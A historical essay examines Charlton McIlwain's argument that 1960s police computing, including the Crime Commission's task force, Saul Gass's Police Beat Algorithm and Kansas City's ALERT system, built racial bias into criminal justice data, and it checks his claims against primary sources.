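# Charlton McIlwain on 1960s police computing and the origins of algorithmic racial bias

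## What does McIlwain argue about police computing and race?

American police departments began using computers in the 1960s, during the civil rights movement and riots in scores of cities. Charlton McIlwain, a professor of media, culture and communication at New York University, argues that officials turned to computing largely in response to Black protest, and that in doing so they built racial profiling (treating people or places as suspect because of race) into criminal justice records and software. He traces both predictive policing (using past data to forecast crime and direct police) and much of the racial bias that people now find in AI to those systems.

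McIlwain trained as a social scientist and first studied racial appeals in election campaigns. *Black Software* (McIlwain, 2019) makes his argument about police computing and race at length, in a group of chapters on the police. *Of course technology perpetuates racism. It was designed that way* condenses the argument. It appeared in MIT Technology Review in June 2020, nine days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. His chapter in the 2022 collection *"You Are Not Expected to Understand This"* covers one piece of software, which he calls the Police Beat Algorithm. Slate ran part of the chapter as *The 1960s Experiment That Created Today's Biased Police Surveillance*. He looked back on the argument in a 2023 interview with the Social Science Research Council, *Black Participation in the Development of Digital Spaces*.

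### Riots and computers in the 1960s

The civil rights movement fought to end legal segregation and win Black Americans an effective vote, and on 6 August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. Five days later, a traffic stop near Watts, a Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles, set off six days of rioting that left 34 people dead. Riots followed in Detroit, Newark and many other cities in the summer of 1967, and Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission to find out why. The commission blamed white racism for the condition of Black neighbourhoods. More riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. on 4 April 1968. In Kansas City, Missouri, students marched to City Hall on the day of King's funeral, and police fired tear gas at them. Kalat writes in *Nervous System* that police killed five Black men and a teenager, all unarmed, in the riot that followed. Officials called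 such events "civil disorder", while McIlwain prefers "uprisings" and puts "riots" in quotation marks.

The United States had about 18,000 computers in 1964, nearly all of them in government, the armed forces, large companies and universities. Few Black Americans had access to one. In *Black Software*, McIlwain writes that MIT decided in the spring of 1964 that it could handle only a single-digit number of Black students. IBM, the leading manufacturer, screened would-be programmers with an aptitude test, and Black applicants who failed it got a reputation as unteachable. When federal equal-opportunity rules pushed the company to recruit more widely, he says, it advertised jobs with requirements that it knew would exclude most Black applicants. So the people whose data the police would soon be storing had almost no say in how the police used it.

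### The argument in five steps

McIlwain argues through a story rather than stated premises, but the story can be divided into five claims. Each could be false even if all the earlier ones are true.

1. Political leaders defined Black protest and Black neighbourhoods as the crime problem. In the Slate excerpt McIlwain writes that many white Americans took Watts as confirmation that Black people were lawless, and that this view of Watts "put a face to the problem" for the Crime Commission, the panel on law enforcement that Johnson had set up in 1965. There is a rival explanation to rule out: violent crime rose by half between 1964 and 1968, by Kalat's figures, and a government might have wanted to do something about that with or without riots.

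2. Federal programs and IBM offered computing as the remedy. McIlwain points to the Science and Technology Task Force, which Johnson added to the Crime Commission in the spring of 1966, and to the official complaint that over 200,000 scientists and engineers worked on military problems while a handful worked on crime. IBM had its own interest. It sponsored a CBS television special on Watts and went after federal contracts for processing fingerprints and deploying patrols, as Akpan recounts in *Cleared History*, a feature on the book.

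3. The people who built the systems put that definition into the data and the rules. His main exhibit is the Police Beat Algorithm, a procedure for dividing a city into patrol areas. In a summary of the Slate piece, Thompson, in *Computing Fear in Black and Brown Communities*, reports that it involved separate norms of expected crime for white and Black residents. This is the easiest of the five to check, since a formula either contains such a term or does not.

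4. Police used the systems against Black communities. Here the case is Kansas City, which brought in a police computer system in the summer after the 1968 riot. McIlwain calls the later version, ALERT II, the city's "solution to the social, political, and criminal threat posed by black people", a passage that the reviewer Apata quotes in *Charlton McIlwain, 'Black Software'*.

5. Today's tools inherit the result. McIlwain writes in the opening of the Slate piece that the 1960s experiment ["laid the cornerstone"]() of the present surveillance infrastructure. In a book talk, published as Data & Society's *Black Software*, he recalled reading that the New York police had been secretly sharing camera images with IBM for five years and thinking that it was really "a 50 year story".

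The last claim is the least precise. McIlwain tends to express it with words such as "cornerstone" and "foundation", which could mean several things. A later system might reuse old code or arrest records, come from the same agency or vendor, or merely reflect the same way of thinking about crime. A historian would have to look in different places for evidence of each kind of connection.

### What "designed that way" means

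The words "designed that way" appear in the headline of the 2020 essay but not in its text. In the text, McIlwain argues that design starts with somebody's description of a problem. If the people in charge say the problem is crime, and picture crime as Black, then a machine that does its job well will target Black people, whatever the programmer believes.

His example from that spring is contact tracing, which could do harm without anyone writing racist code. Health officials first meant it to fight the coronavirus. Then figures showed that Black, Latino and Indigenous people were catching the virus at higher rates, and in McIlwain's telling the public began to see those groups as the threat. After Floyd's murder brought thousands into the streets, he wondered how long the police would take to use the same tools on protesters.

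That is one meaning of bias by design, a biased definition of the problem. McIlwain also uses two others and shifts among the three without much warning. One is racist intent, meaning that somebody wanted the machine to hold Black people down. The other is biased data. Police records reflect where officers patrolled and whom they arrested, so a computer that processes them faithfully will reproduce the pattern even if everyone involved means well. Testing his argument requires different evidence for each meaning. Evidence of intent would have to come from letters, minutes or speeches. A biased definition should show up in the instructions that officials gave the engineers, and biased data in the variables and the arrest files.

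McIlwain alleges intent most strongly in his book *Black Software* and in his conference work. In the book, he writes that engineers developed computing technology "to keep black America docile and in its place". He also compares police software to an antivirus program, made to "identify, isolate and remove America's greatest problem: black people". In the abstract of *Computerize the Race Problem?* (2020), a talk for a conference on AI ethics, he writes that the men who built the first "thinking" machines "conspired" with industry and government to make racial justice campaigners the problem their computers would solve.

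Other passages, by contrast, suggest indifference and a lack of foresight rather than a conspiracy. Writing about ALERT II and similar systems, McIlwain says that police officials who invested in computing also committed themselves to treating people as data, "whether they anticipated it or not (and all evidence points to not)". In the same book, he accuses MIT of an "epic lack of concern". In a Slate essay, *The Three Civil Rights–Era Leaders Who Warned of Computers and Racism*, he describes many engineers of the day as seemingly indifferent to the civil rights movement.

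In the 2023 interview, McIlwain says that people in the 1960s made no connection between computing and race, then says within a few minutes that the rationale for turning computers on the "race problem" was "stark and explicit". The two statements are consistent if the first is about technologists and the second is about politicians and officials. He probably means this, though he does not make the distinction himself. On that reading, the engineers would have been contractors who never asked what the job was for, and "conspired" would be too strong a word for what they did.

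McIlwain discusses data mostly through the views of Roy Wilkins, the longtime head of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Wilkins knew that white Americans associated Black people with crime. McIlwain writes that Wilkins feared this association "and data that confirmed it" would go into a powerful computer system that could store and distribute it widely. McIlwain himself worries less about skewed samples than about data distancing officers from the people they police. Once a department works from data, he argues, crime becomes something done by people with whom the officers have no relationship at all.

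McIlwain's argument depends most on the claim about how officials defined the problem, which is also the most defensible of the three. It can hold even if the officials were sincere and the programmers careful. It also explains how a system can do racial harm when nobody has entered race as a variable, which talk of conspiracy does not. Brown reports in *3 ways to make technology more equitable* that McIlwain illustrated the claim at the EmTech MIT conference with mortgage software that charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more because its makers had designed it to maximise price and had not thought about the history of lending.

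### The other half of the book

McIlwain set out to learn where Black Lives Matter had learned to organise online, not to write about the police. He expected that history to begin in the early 1990s. Then he asked William Murrell, a former IBM engineer who had owned a large computer store in Boston, when he first went online, and Murrell said 1978. About half of *Black Software* follows Murrell and others like him. Derrick Brown helped create the Universal Black Pages, a search directory for Black websites. Ken Onwere co-founded AfroNet, a volunteer network of electronic bulletin boards, in 1993, and E. David Ellington and Malcolm CasSelle launched the online service NetNoir with money from AOL in 1995. McIlwain told the Data & Society audience that 5.2 million African Americans had a computer at home that year, compared with 40 million whites, and that talk of a "digital divide" had erased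 these Black computer owners. Most of the businesses later failed or changed hands because they lacked capital.

These stories support McIlwain's view that computing could have developed differently, as does what civil rights leaders said about automation at the time. The labour leader A. Philip Randolph held that technology was a collective creation and that the public should share in its benefits. Bayard Rustin, who organised the 1963 March on Washington, expected automation to hurt Black workers first and wanted the government to plan for it. Wilkins, in McIlwain's account, argued that Black people should have a stake in the computing revolution and that computers might help people look at race without prejudice. Johnson, by contrast, asked his Crime Commission how computers could help fight crime. "From where I sit, we chose the wrong path," McIlwain said at EmTech. Nobody can test where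 the other path would have led, but prominent people in the 1960s were already asking how Black people could share in the benefits of new technology and be protected from its harms.

### His remedy

In the 2020 essay, McIlwain asks people to stop conflating crime, violence or disease with Black and brown people, because doing so risks turning those people into the thing the technology must eliminate. At EmTech he added that engineers, regulators and marketers should learn the history of discrimination in their own fields and start from questions like Wilkins's. He doubts that fixing the code alone is enough. In the 2023 interview he says people hope to "tinker" an algorithm into fairness because they mistakenly believe that technology and race have separate histories.

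This advice is more for the people who commission a system than for those who write it, and it is hard to apply. Crime is a real problem, and people in poor Black neighbourhoods suffer a good deal of it. A police chief could agree with McIlwain entirely, declare that the target is burglary and not any group of people, and still send the cars to the same streets. McIlwain offers no test for whether someone has framed a problem properly. He cites a start-up called Parity as a company on the right track, but it sells a platform for reducing bias in algorithms, which looks rather like the tinkering he distrusts. He would presumably answer that Parity treats the faulty system as the problem, and not the people it sorts.

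### What reviewers made of the police chapters

The book was generally well received. Pavithra Suresh and Alexander Monea, in the journal Technology and Culture, called it "groundbreaking". Emerson (2021), in *Excavating Future Histories of the Internet*, admired the work behind it, which included 15 interviews and research in corporate records, government documents and archives, IBM's among them, but her review focuses on AfroNet and has little on the police. Anita Say Chan, who hosted the Data & Society talk, described the contribution of the police chapters well when she said that historians of computing know how the Cold War shaped the field but are much less used to treating domestic unrest as one of the forces behind it. Meredith Broussard, in *More than a Glitch*, has since drawn on McIlwain for the history of police faith in software.

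Apata, an independent scholar, finds serious research in the book but little rigorous argument or engagement with other scholarship. Apata's main complaint is that McIlwain relies on the motives of racist designers, when software can produce racist results that nobody intended and Black engineers could write such software too. This criticism is fair for the "docile" and antivirus passages, but it doesn't address McIlwain's argument about who defines the problem, which doesn't depend on designers being racist. Apata also notes that McIlwain turns quotations into reported speech, mostly in italics, and Chan mentioned passages that imagine what historical figures might have said to one another. McIlwain told the same audience that he is not a historian. The style is a drawback for readers who want to know exactly what an official said in 1966.

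Raihan, in *We Need Community Control of Technology, Nothing Less*, prefers the police half of the book, where McIlwain's "strengths shine through". Raihan criticizes the book from the left, arguing that McIlwain neglects class and the private ownership of technology, and that he wants Black people to "outrun" white supremacy when they should overthrow it. Raihan also points out that the Black Panther Party added community control of modern technology to its program in 1972, which McIlwain leaves out. "Outrun" is McIlwain's word, but he has since described his question about whether technology could ever help people outrun white supremacy as largely rhetorical, and his bleak remarks on technology in 2023 suggest that his answer is no. The point about ownership is harder to dismiss, since the same companies would still sell to the same police departments if officials framed problems differently.

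Apata, Raihan and Emerson disagree on many points, but all three accept McIlwain's account of the 1960s without comparing it with the Crime Commission's reports or with what IBM's engineers published.

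## Did the unrest of the 1960s create federal crime computing?

The unrest of the 1960s did not create federal crime computing on its own. Johnson set up the Crime Commission before Watts, and federal officials were recommending police computers before the riots in Newark and Detroit. But the riots influenced what the government's engineers wanted those computers to do, and they helped persuade Congress to pay for them. The first two steps of McIlwain's argument are that leaders treated Black protest as the crime problem and then offered computing as the remedy. These steps explain the funding better than they explain where the idea came from.

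### Which came first

Johnson told Congress on 8 March 1965 that he would appoint a national commission on crime. He signed the executive order on 23 July, according to the Commission's general report, *The Challenge of Crime in a Free Society* (1967). The Watts riot began 19 days later. McIlwain writes that the Commission saw what its problem looked like through white Americans' view of Watts, but this can only describe how the members came to see a job they already had.

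The earlier Harlem riot of July 1964 fits his argument better. It began after a police officer shot dead a 15-year-old Black boy in New York, and it lasted several nights. Rochester and Philadelphia also had riots that summer, and in the autumn Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, campaigned against Johnson on crime in the streets. By early 1965, Black unrest was therefore one of several reasons for Johnson to act on crime.

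James Vorenberg, the Harvard law professor who directed the Commission's staff, described its work in a speech in June 1966, ten months after Watts. Vorenberg (1966) explained that Johnson had given the Commission 18 months to find out what was and was not known about crime and to recommend how to overhaul criminal justice. He mentioned riots once, in a list of things that make good newspaper copy. He knew that people blamed the civil rights movement, among many other things, for unsafe streets, but said such causes were very difficult to prove or disprove. He was troubled by how little was known about crime. He suspected that poor people suffered much of the crime that went unreported, and he had met a police chief who could not tell whether his good figures came from better policing or a rainy month. Vorenberg may have given his Harvard audience a more liberal account of the Commission's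 purpose than Congress heard, but nothing in the speech suggests that he saw the Commission's work as a response to Watts.

Vorenberg also cast some doubt on the main rival explanation, rising violence. He said reported murders and rapes had barely kept pace with the population, while larceny, burglary and car theft had risen steeply. Most of the jump in violent crime between 1964 and 1968 came after Johnson created the Commission.

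The Commission set up the Science and Technology Task Force later, in April 1966, with help from a small grants office in the Justice Department. McIlwain's date, the "spring of 1966", is right, but he says Johnson set it up. The task force's engineers did most of their work that summer and fall. The Commission published their recommendations in its general report in February 1967, and their full technical volume followed later that year.

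Alfred Blumstein, the operations researcher who directed the Task Force, recalled in 2018 that it had been an afterthought. This fits the timing, since the Commission had already used half of its 18 months when the Task Force was created. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington saw computing as its great answer to Black protest. Watts could still have prompted the Task Force, which, unlike the Commission, was created after the unrest there. But in the excerpt on the history site Bunk, McIlwain supports this link only with the order of events.

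### Who ran the Task Force

McIlwain mistakenly writes in the same excerpt that the president appointed Saul Gass, an IBM mathematician, to lead the Task Force. The preface to the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Task Force Report* (1967) puts the work under Blumstein's overall direction and lists Gass as one of nine regular staff members, responsible for police operations. The Institute was a non-profit research organisation that worked mainly for the Pentagon, and a Justice Department grant passed through the Defense Department funded its work on the report. The mistake affects McIlwain's argument because he takes Gass's leadership as a sign that Gass agreed with the administration that the police were the right institution to solve the crime problem, but Gass did not choose the Task Force's priorities as a director would have.

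McIlwain also presents the complaint that few scientists worked on crime as Johnson's justification for the Task Force. The words come from the opening of the science chapter in the Crime Commission's general report and appeared ten months after the Task Force began, so they can't be the reason Johnson gave for starting it.

McIlwain's argument about IBM is better supported. The preface lists five people from IBM, more than from any other company. Eugene Fubini, an IBM vice president, sat on the seven-member advisory committee, and Gass was on the staff. Norbert Halloran, William Offutt and Claude Walston were consultants on courts and information systems. IBM employees were thus helping to write the government's advice on whether the police should buy computers, which was a conflict of interest even if nobody behaved badly.

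In the preface, the Institute for Defense Analyses also admits that the scientists had "little prior knowledge" of criminal justice and so relied heavily on the Commission's staff and on criminal justice officials to identify the problems. Eight big-city police departments, including Los Angeles, gave advice and let staff members see their operations. The admission supports McIlwain's argument more than anything about Gass does, because if the engineers inherited a slanted picture of crime, they would have got it from these sources.

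### What the engineers recommended

The sociologist Boguslaw opened *Science, Technology and the Criminal Justice System*, his review of the volume, by joking that "Science", "Technology" and "Task Force Report" had taken the place of words like God, Country and Motherhood. In the volume itself, Blumstein's staff aimed to reduce crime, assumed that the threat of arrest deters it, and looked for the cheapest way to make arrest more likely.

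The staff studied 1,905 crimes that the Los Angeles police had recorded in two of the city's 15 field divisions in January 1966. The police solved 86 percent of the cases in which the crime report named a suspect and 12 percent of the rest. Officers reached emergency calls in an average of 4.1 minutes when they made an arrest and 6.3 minutes when the crime stayed unsolved. The staff warned that faster responses might not have caused the arrests, since officers may hurry to calls where an arrest looks likely. They then compared possible purchases in a model of an imaginary city of 500,000 people and found that automating the police communications centre would save the most seconds per dollar.

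Under the system they proposed, a clerk would take a call and type the address, the kind of incident and its priority into a computer. The computer would hold the location of every patrol car, pick the best one and send it an order. If the officer didn't acknowledge within about ten seconds, the computer would try another car. Processing a call took several minutes at the time, and the staff thought they could cut that to between 30 and 60 seconds.

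McIlwain is right that the engineers were thinking about Watts. A city without riots could also have wanted a dispatching computer, but the chapter on dispatching repeatedly returns to riots. The Institute for Defense Analyses reported that in Watts, police from different areas shared hopelessly crowded radio channels or could not reach one another at all, and some commanders could not talk to their own men. Its staff suggested storing riot plans in the dispatching computer so that it could send units to the disorder and keep enough cars elsewhere. They also proposed emergency command centres with scrambled radio. Elsewhere in the report, they reviewed nonlethal weapons for use on crowds and noted that police dogs had perhaps become too inflammatory a symbol in some situations.

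But they concentrated on index crimes, the seven serious offences that the FBI used to measure crime, and gave "only limited attention" to public disorder. Several of their ideas had nothing to do with race or protest. They wanted car ignitions that were harder to bypass, a single emergency telephone number, and a second grand jury in Washington, D.C., which they estimated by computer simulation would shorten the wait for trial by a quarter.

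The staff also gave limited attention to white-collar crime, such as price fixing and tax evasion, and made no attempt to address the causes of crime. The Commission took a broader view. Its 19 members included Whitney Young, head of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and James Parsons, a Black federal judge. They recommended continued efforts against segregated schools and housing, and they attacked the belief that crime is the vice of a few people, citing a survey in which 91 percent of respondents admitted to acts that could have sent them to jail. McIlwain's claim about how leaders defined the crime problem is too simple for the Commission's report, but it fits the Task Force better, since the engineers narrowed the problem to street crime and police response. Even if nobody mentioned race, that choice was bound to direct the new machines toward poor neighbourhoods.

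The other large recommendation was for criminal justice information systems. A national computer would hold records of stolen cars and wanted persons and answer police queries within seconds or minutes. States would keep fuller directories of people's arrests and sentences. Cities would store crime and arrest reports and analyse them to decide where to send patrols. The Institute for Defense Analyses listed other possible files, including one on the known associates of repeat offenders and a local system that would match crimes against "field interviews", the notes officers write about people they stop and question. A file of field interviews grows with every stop, whether or not the person has done anything wrong. It is closer to McIlwain's concern than riot control is.

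Blumstein's staff did see dangers in this. They calculated that a radio transmitter in every American car would drastically reduce car theft, but cautioned that it might create "an intolerable climate of surveillance". They wrote that paper files had protected privacy because they were slow to search, and that computers would remove some of this protection. Records could be wrong, fall into the wrong hands, or follow people long after the information had stopped being useful. The engineers deserve credit for writing this in 1967, but they discussed privacy as a problem for everybody and did not ask whose records would fill the files.

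### Appendix J

Ronald Christensen of the University of California came close to answering that question in the last appendix of the volume. He set out to estimate what share of Americans would be arrested at least once in their lives, traffic offences aside, if arrest rates stayed as they were in 1965. For each age *t* he needed the number of first arrests, *F*, the number of people of that age, *M*, and the chance of living that long, *L*. The lifetime chance of arrest is then the sum over all ages:

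*P* = Σ *L*ₜ × *F*ₜ / *M*ₜ

Christensen checked his calculation with a rougher one. Police forces covering about two-thirds of the country reported 4.43 million arrests of males in 1965. He estimated that one in eight of these was a first arrest, or about 554,000. The population those forces served included about 1.18 million 16-year-old boys. If all first arrests happened at 16, 47 percent of boys would be arrested. The full calculation, which corrected for the share of people in cities, gave 50 percent for males and 12 percent for females. The Crime Commission published a more cautious figure of 40 percent for boys as evidence that criminals are not a small, separate class.

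Christensen then divided the results by race. His estimates for cities and suburbs, in percent, were:

| | White males | Nonwhite males | White females | Nonwhite females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 58 | 90 | 14 | 25 |
| Suburbs | 30 | 55 | 7 | 12 |

A footnote describes the 90 percent as only a general estimate, and it is shaky. It is proportional to the share of arrests that are first arrests, which Christensen put at 15 percent for whites and 8 percent for nonwhites. Both figures came from adults convicted of felonies in Washington, D.C., a sample that he admitted was probably biased toward repeat offenders. If he had used 15 percent for both groups, the figure for nonwhite men in cities would have been about 169 percent, which is impossible.

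He added that once sex, income and place of residence are taken into account, race makes little further difference. Two sentences earlier, he had written that no data linking arrests to income were available. He was using race as a rough guide to income and then assuming that income explained the gap. Income may have explained much of it, but he had no way of knowing, and his own table shows wide gaps between white and nonwhite people of the same sex in the same kind of place.

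He also treated arrest as something that happens to a certain kind of person, and wrote of a "phenomenon of arrest-proneness" because the same people were arrested repeatedly. But an arrest is also a police officer's decision. Drunkenness accounted for three in ten of the arrests in his data, and the Crime Commission had warned that the number of drunkenness arrests may depend more on police policy than on how much people drink. It also found that police discriminated against the homeless and the poor when making these arrests. Appendix J does not repeat the warning about police policy.

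The appendix supports McIlwain better than most of the evidence he uses. If Christensen's figures were even roughly right, state directories of arrest records would eventually have listed most nonwhite men in American cities. The government's own experts published that estimate in 1967, in the volume where they recommended the directories. The appendix is evidence of biased data and a lack of curiosity about race, but not of a plan to target Black people.

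### Simulmatics and the riot interviews

In his 2020 essay McIlwain describes another link between the riots and crime computing, the Simulmatics Corporation. The company, founded in 1959, had simulated voters for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign and later did research for the Pentagon in Vietnam. In 1967 the Kerner Commission hired it to study the news media's role in the riots. Its researchers analysed newspaper and television coverage in 15 cities and interviewed people where riots had occurred. McIlwain writes that they also collected information on where people had gone during a riot and whom they had dealt with, in order to trace how information travelled among protesters and identify their leaders. By the end of the decade, he says, this kind of information had helped create criminal justice information systems.

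The dates count against McIlwain's account, because the Crime Commission recommended such systems in February 1967, five months before the unrest in Newark and Detroit. The FBI had opened its National Crime Information Center, a computer file of stolen property and wanted persons, at the beginning of that year, with terminals at 15 police agencies. The Institute for Defense Analyses could already use experience from similar systems in California and St. Louis to estimate the costs of a national one. Interviews from the second half of 1967 might have influenced later systems. To show that, McIlwain would need to identify a police department that received the interviews or copied the method, and his essay doesn't do so.

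Jill Lepore's history of Simulmatics, *If Then* (2020), gives another reason for doubt. Lepore describes a firm that promised far more than it could deliver and went bankrupt in 1970. She sees it as a forerunner of today's data companies because it aimed to predict and steer people's behaviour, not because its machines worked well.

### The money

Federal spending on local police began on a small scale. The Law Enforcement Assistance Act, which Johnson proposed in March 1965 and signed six weeks after Watts, gave the Justice Department a few million dollars a year for experiments, and some of this paid for the Task Force. But Blumstein's staff estimated that 1 percent of the country's criminal justice budget would be about $50 million a year, and that research and development needed several times that.

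The larger sums came after more riots. Johnson signed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in June 1968, two months after the riots that followed King's murder. The act created the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA), which passed most of its money to the states. It could pay 75 percent of the cost of riot-control programs, compared with 60 percent for most other kinds. Its budget grew from about $60 million in the first year to more than $800 million a year by the mid-1970s. Much of this went on ordinary police equipment, but from 1969 the LEAA also paid for Project SEARCH, in which a group of states exchanged criminal histories by computer. Fear of ordinary crime and anger at Supreme Court rulings on suspects' rights also helped to pass the act, so the riots don't fully explain the funding. But the higher rate for riot control is direct evidence that Congress had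 the unrest in mind, and McIlwain's argument is stronger for 1968 than for 1965 or 1966.

The historian Elizabeth Hinton makes a better case for the first step of McIlwain's argument than he does. In *From the War on Poverty to the War on Crime* (2016), she begins with the Kennedy administration's programs against juvenile delinquency, in which federal officials concentrated on Black city neighbourhoods and blamed their troubles partly on supposed failings in Black families and culture. Johnson's officials kept that view when they turned to policing after the riots of 1964, and over the following years the police took over work from social programs. Computers are a small part of her account, which doesn't depend on Watts. If she is right, the engineers who arrived in 1966 were working with an idea of the crime problem that federal officials had held for about five years.

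## What did the Police Beat Algorithm do, and how was it used?

The Police Beat Algorithm divided a police district into patrol beats, one for each patrol car, with about the same amount of work in each. In *On the division of police districts into patrol beats* (1968), Saul Gass tested it on crime figures from Cleveland. His formula has no term for race, but it could still have sent more police to Black neighbourhoods because it counted the crimes that police had recorded. Two later writers say that the Kansas City police used it, but neither cites a police record.

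### The problem Gass chose

Gass presented the work at a computing conference the year after the Task Force's report came out. He hoped to interest programmers and mathematicians in police work, and listed 12 problems for them. They included how many officers a city needs, which unit should answer a call, and how to judge a police department when people disagree about what its job is. He tackled only one of them, how to split a district among patrol units so that each has the same workload.

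Police planners could already draw beats with roughly equal workloads by hand. The International Association of Chiefs of Police advised them to score small zones of a city, usually census tracts (neighbourhood-sized areas used for population statistics), by the amount of police work in each, then join neighbouring tracts until the totals were about equal. Planners calculated the score by multiplying the number of incidents of each kind by a weight for their importance and the time they took. Each of the seven index crimes counted 4, other offences 3, and traffic accidents and most arrests 2. Arrests for drunkenness counted 1, according to Thompson.

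Thompson sees bias in these weights, since a burglary counts as much as a murder and a traffic accident counts more than drunkenness. But the weights make some sense as a rough guide to how long a patrol unit will be busy, and they came from the police chiefs, not from Gass or the Task Force. The weight on arrests is more worrying, because if officers arrest more people in one neighbourhood, its score rises even if its residents commit no more crime, and the planner then gives it more patrols.

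### The formula

Gass replaced the hand method with mathematics from warehouse planning and political redistricting. Businesses wanted to place a fixed number of warehouses so that serving their customers cost as little as possible. Hess and colleagues had worked on a similar problem in redistricting, where voters take the place of customers and every district needs nearly the same number of people. Gass adapted this approach by using crimes instead of voters.

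Suppose a city has *n* tracts and *k* patrol units. Let *c*ⱼ be the weighted crime in tract *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ the distance between the centres of tracts *i* and *j*. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if tract *j* belongs to the beat centred on tract *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ² *c*ⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

under three conditions:

- Each tract belongs to exactly one beat: Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every *j*.
- There are *k* beats, each with its own central tract: Σᵢ *x*ᵢᵢ = *k*.
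- Each beat's workload stays within set limits of the average. If *C* is the total weighted crime in the city, the average is *C*/*k*, and *a*(*C*/*k*)*x*ᵢᵢ ≤ Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *b*(*C*/*k*)*x*ᵢᵢ for every *i*.

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1.1, for example, no beat could be more than 10 percent above or below the average. The sum is smallest when crimes lie close to the centre of their beat, so the formula favours compact beats. Squaring the distance strengthens this effect, so 50 crimes one mile from the centre add 50 to the total, while the same 50 crimes two miles away add 200.

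Gass solved the formula approximately, using a method from Hess and colleagues. The computer starts with guessed centres and assigns tracts to them, making the formula's value as low as it can while keeping the workloads even. It then finds the new centre of each beat and repeats the process. The formula does not require a beat to be in one piece. Most of the Cleveland beats were, but a few had detached parts.

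### The Cleveland test

Cleveland had 205 census tracts and 58 beats. Gass took his data from the police department's 1966 annual report and tried five measures of workload: index crimes, population, area, crime multiplied by population, and crime multiplied by area. He described these as basic starting measures. He counted index crimes instead of using the police chiefs' full list of weights, so his test left out arrests. The version he tested therefore depended less on officers' choices than the version he described.

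Gass gave full results for District 2, which had nine beats. The police department's beats ranged from 186 to 571 index crimes. When Gass used the procedure to equalise crime across the beats, the range narrowed to between 373 and 478, although the quietest beat was still 14 percent below the average. He reported no trial on the street, so the test doesn't show whether the new beats would have helped officers answer calls faster or catch more people.

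### How it could concentrate police by race

In a hypothetical city, the north and south halves have the same area and population. The police have recorded 600 crimes in the north and 200 in the south, and they have eight cars, so they need eight beats. Dividing the crimes equally gives 800 / 8 = 100 per beat, so the north gets six beats and the south gets two. Dividing the beats by population would have given each half four. Every officer has the same workload, but the north has three times as many police. If most people in the north are Black and most people in the south are white, the heavier patrols fall mainly on Black residents, although nobody has entered race.

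The records would still show 600 crimes in the north and 200 in the south if each half really had 800, but police recorded three-quarters of them in the north and only one-quarter in the south because they had always patrolled the north more heavily. The north would still get six beats, because the formula gives the same result whether the higher count comes from more crime or more policing.

Judging by Cleveland's figures, the shift could have been large in a real city. Gass kept the department's six police districts and redrew beats only within them, so no cars could move from one side of the city to the other in his test. District 5 was on the east side, where nearly all of Cleveland's Black residents lived, and had 8,119 index crimes in ten beats. District 2, on the mostly white west side, had 3,889 in nine. If he had equalised crime across the whole city, at about 558 crimes per beat,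 District 5 would have had 14 or 15 beats and District 2 would have had seven.

That would not obviously have been unfair. Under the existing map, District 5 had almost twice as many crimes per beat as District 2, and people in District 5 who called the police may have waited longer for help. The Kerner Commission heard complaints that police were slow to respond in Black neighbourhoods, and it thought one reason was that there were too few officers for the number of calls. Police also learn of most index crimes from victims' reports, so the counts depend less on where officers patrol than counts of drunkenness arrests do. But patrol officers also stop and question people, and extra cars in District 5 would have led to more of these stops.

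### McIlwain's reading

In Cleveland, the Police Beat Algorithm only set the boundaries between beats. It did not collect data, although McIlwain opens his Slate piece by describing it as a software system that helped police collect crime data and decide where to focus their efforts. In the extract on Bunk, he says it addressed both how to divide a city and how to deploy police across it. Gass treated these as separate problems, and for allocating officers to districts and shifts he pointed to R. F. Crowther's work for the St. Louis police.

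McIlwain also writes in the Bunk extract that Gass "frequently" highlighted the need for riot plans. In the 1968 paper, Gass mentions them once, in a list of long-range planning needs that also includes new buildings and equipment. He does not mention the July 1966 riot in Hough, a Black neighbourhood of Cleveland, although his figures come from that city and year. McIlwain may have been thinking of the Task Force's report, which has much more about riots and for which Gass handled police operations.

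Other writers make stronger claims than McIlwain does in that extract. Kalat says the algorithm promised automated profiles of suspects. Gass did want computers to match suspects to crimes, but he listed this as an unsolved problem, and a procedure for drawing beats could not do it. Thompson makes the claim that would be most damaging if true, that the algorithm used separate norms of crime for white and Black residents. But race is not one of Gass's five measures, and he set no norms for any group. Thompson may have misread McIlwain's Slate piece.

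Gass's plans for the next stage of his research are the best evidence for McIlwain's argument. Gass was preparing a system for Alexandria, Virginia, in which a planner would mark the centres of beats on a map and a plotter would draw the results. The computer would hold property values and quarterly figures on crime, welfare and health, which planners could analyse alongside census data for each side of a street. They would use a 16-column keyboard to choose what to include in the measure of workload. Gass's examples were murder, street miles and "welfare cases".

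A family's being on welfare does not create work for police patrols. If a planner had followed Gass's example and counted welfare cases, the procedure would have drawn smaller beats in poor neighbourhoods whether or not they had more crime. In many American cities, this would have meant more police for Black residents. Gass does not explain the example, and he may have chosen it only because the figures were in the file. Even so, it is better evidence than the riot plans for McIlwain's argument about how people define a problem, because an engineer who showed no interest in race thought it natural to offer poverty as a measure for planning patrols.

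Gass's procedure seems to have had little influence even among specialists. In *Police Districting Problem*, a review of research on designing patrol areas, Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Vitoriano (2020) name a 1972 model by Mitchell as the first and do not include Gass in their table of studies. Mitchell measured workload by the time officers would need to travel to calls and deal with them, which reflects how busy a patrol is more closely than a count that gives a stolen car the same weight as a murder. Liberatore and colleagues add that police departments still often rely on the experience and intuition of a few experts.

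### ALERT

Kansas City's ALERT was a working police computer system. By Kalat's account, it began on 1 July 1968, 12 weeks after the city's riot that April. It gave officers on the street access to a central computer and had a link to the FBI's computer in Washington. The target for answering a radio request was ten seconds.

The Kansas City Police Department had probably started planning ALERT before the riot, since 12 weeks is very little time to choose, pay for, program and install a computer system for a whole department. Planning perhaps began when the FBI opened its own computer file in January 1967. Kalat presents ALERT as the police chief's answer to the riot, much as McIlwain does with ALERT II, but cites no contract or purchase order that would date the decision. The account of the system in the department's *Annual Report for 1973* does not cover its origins. The riot may have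 sped up the work or made it easier to fund.

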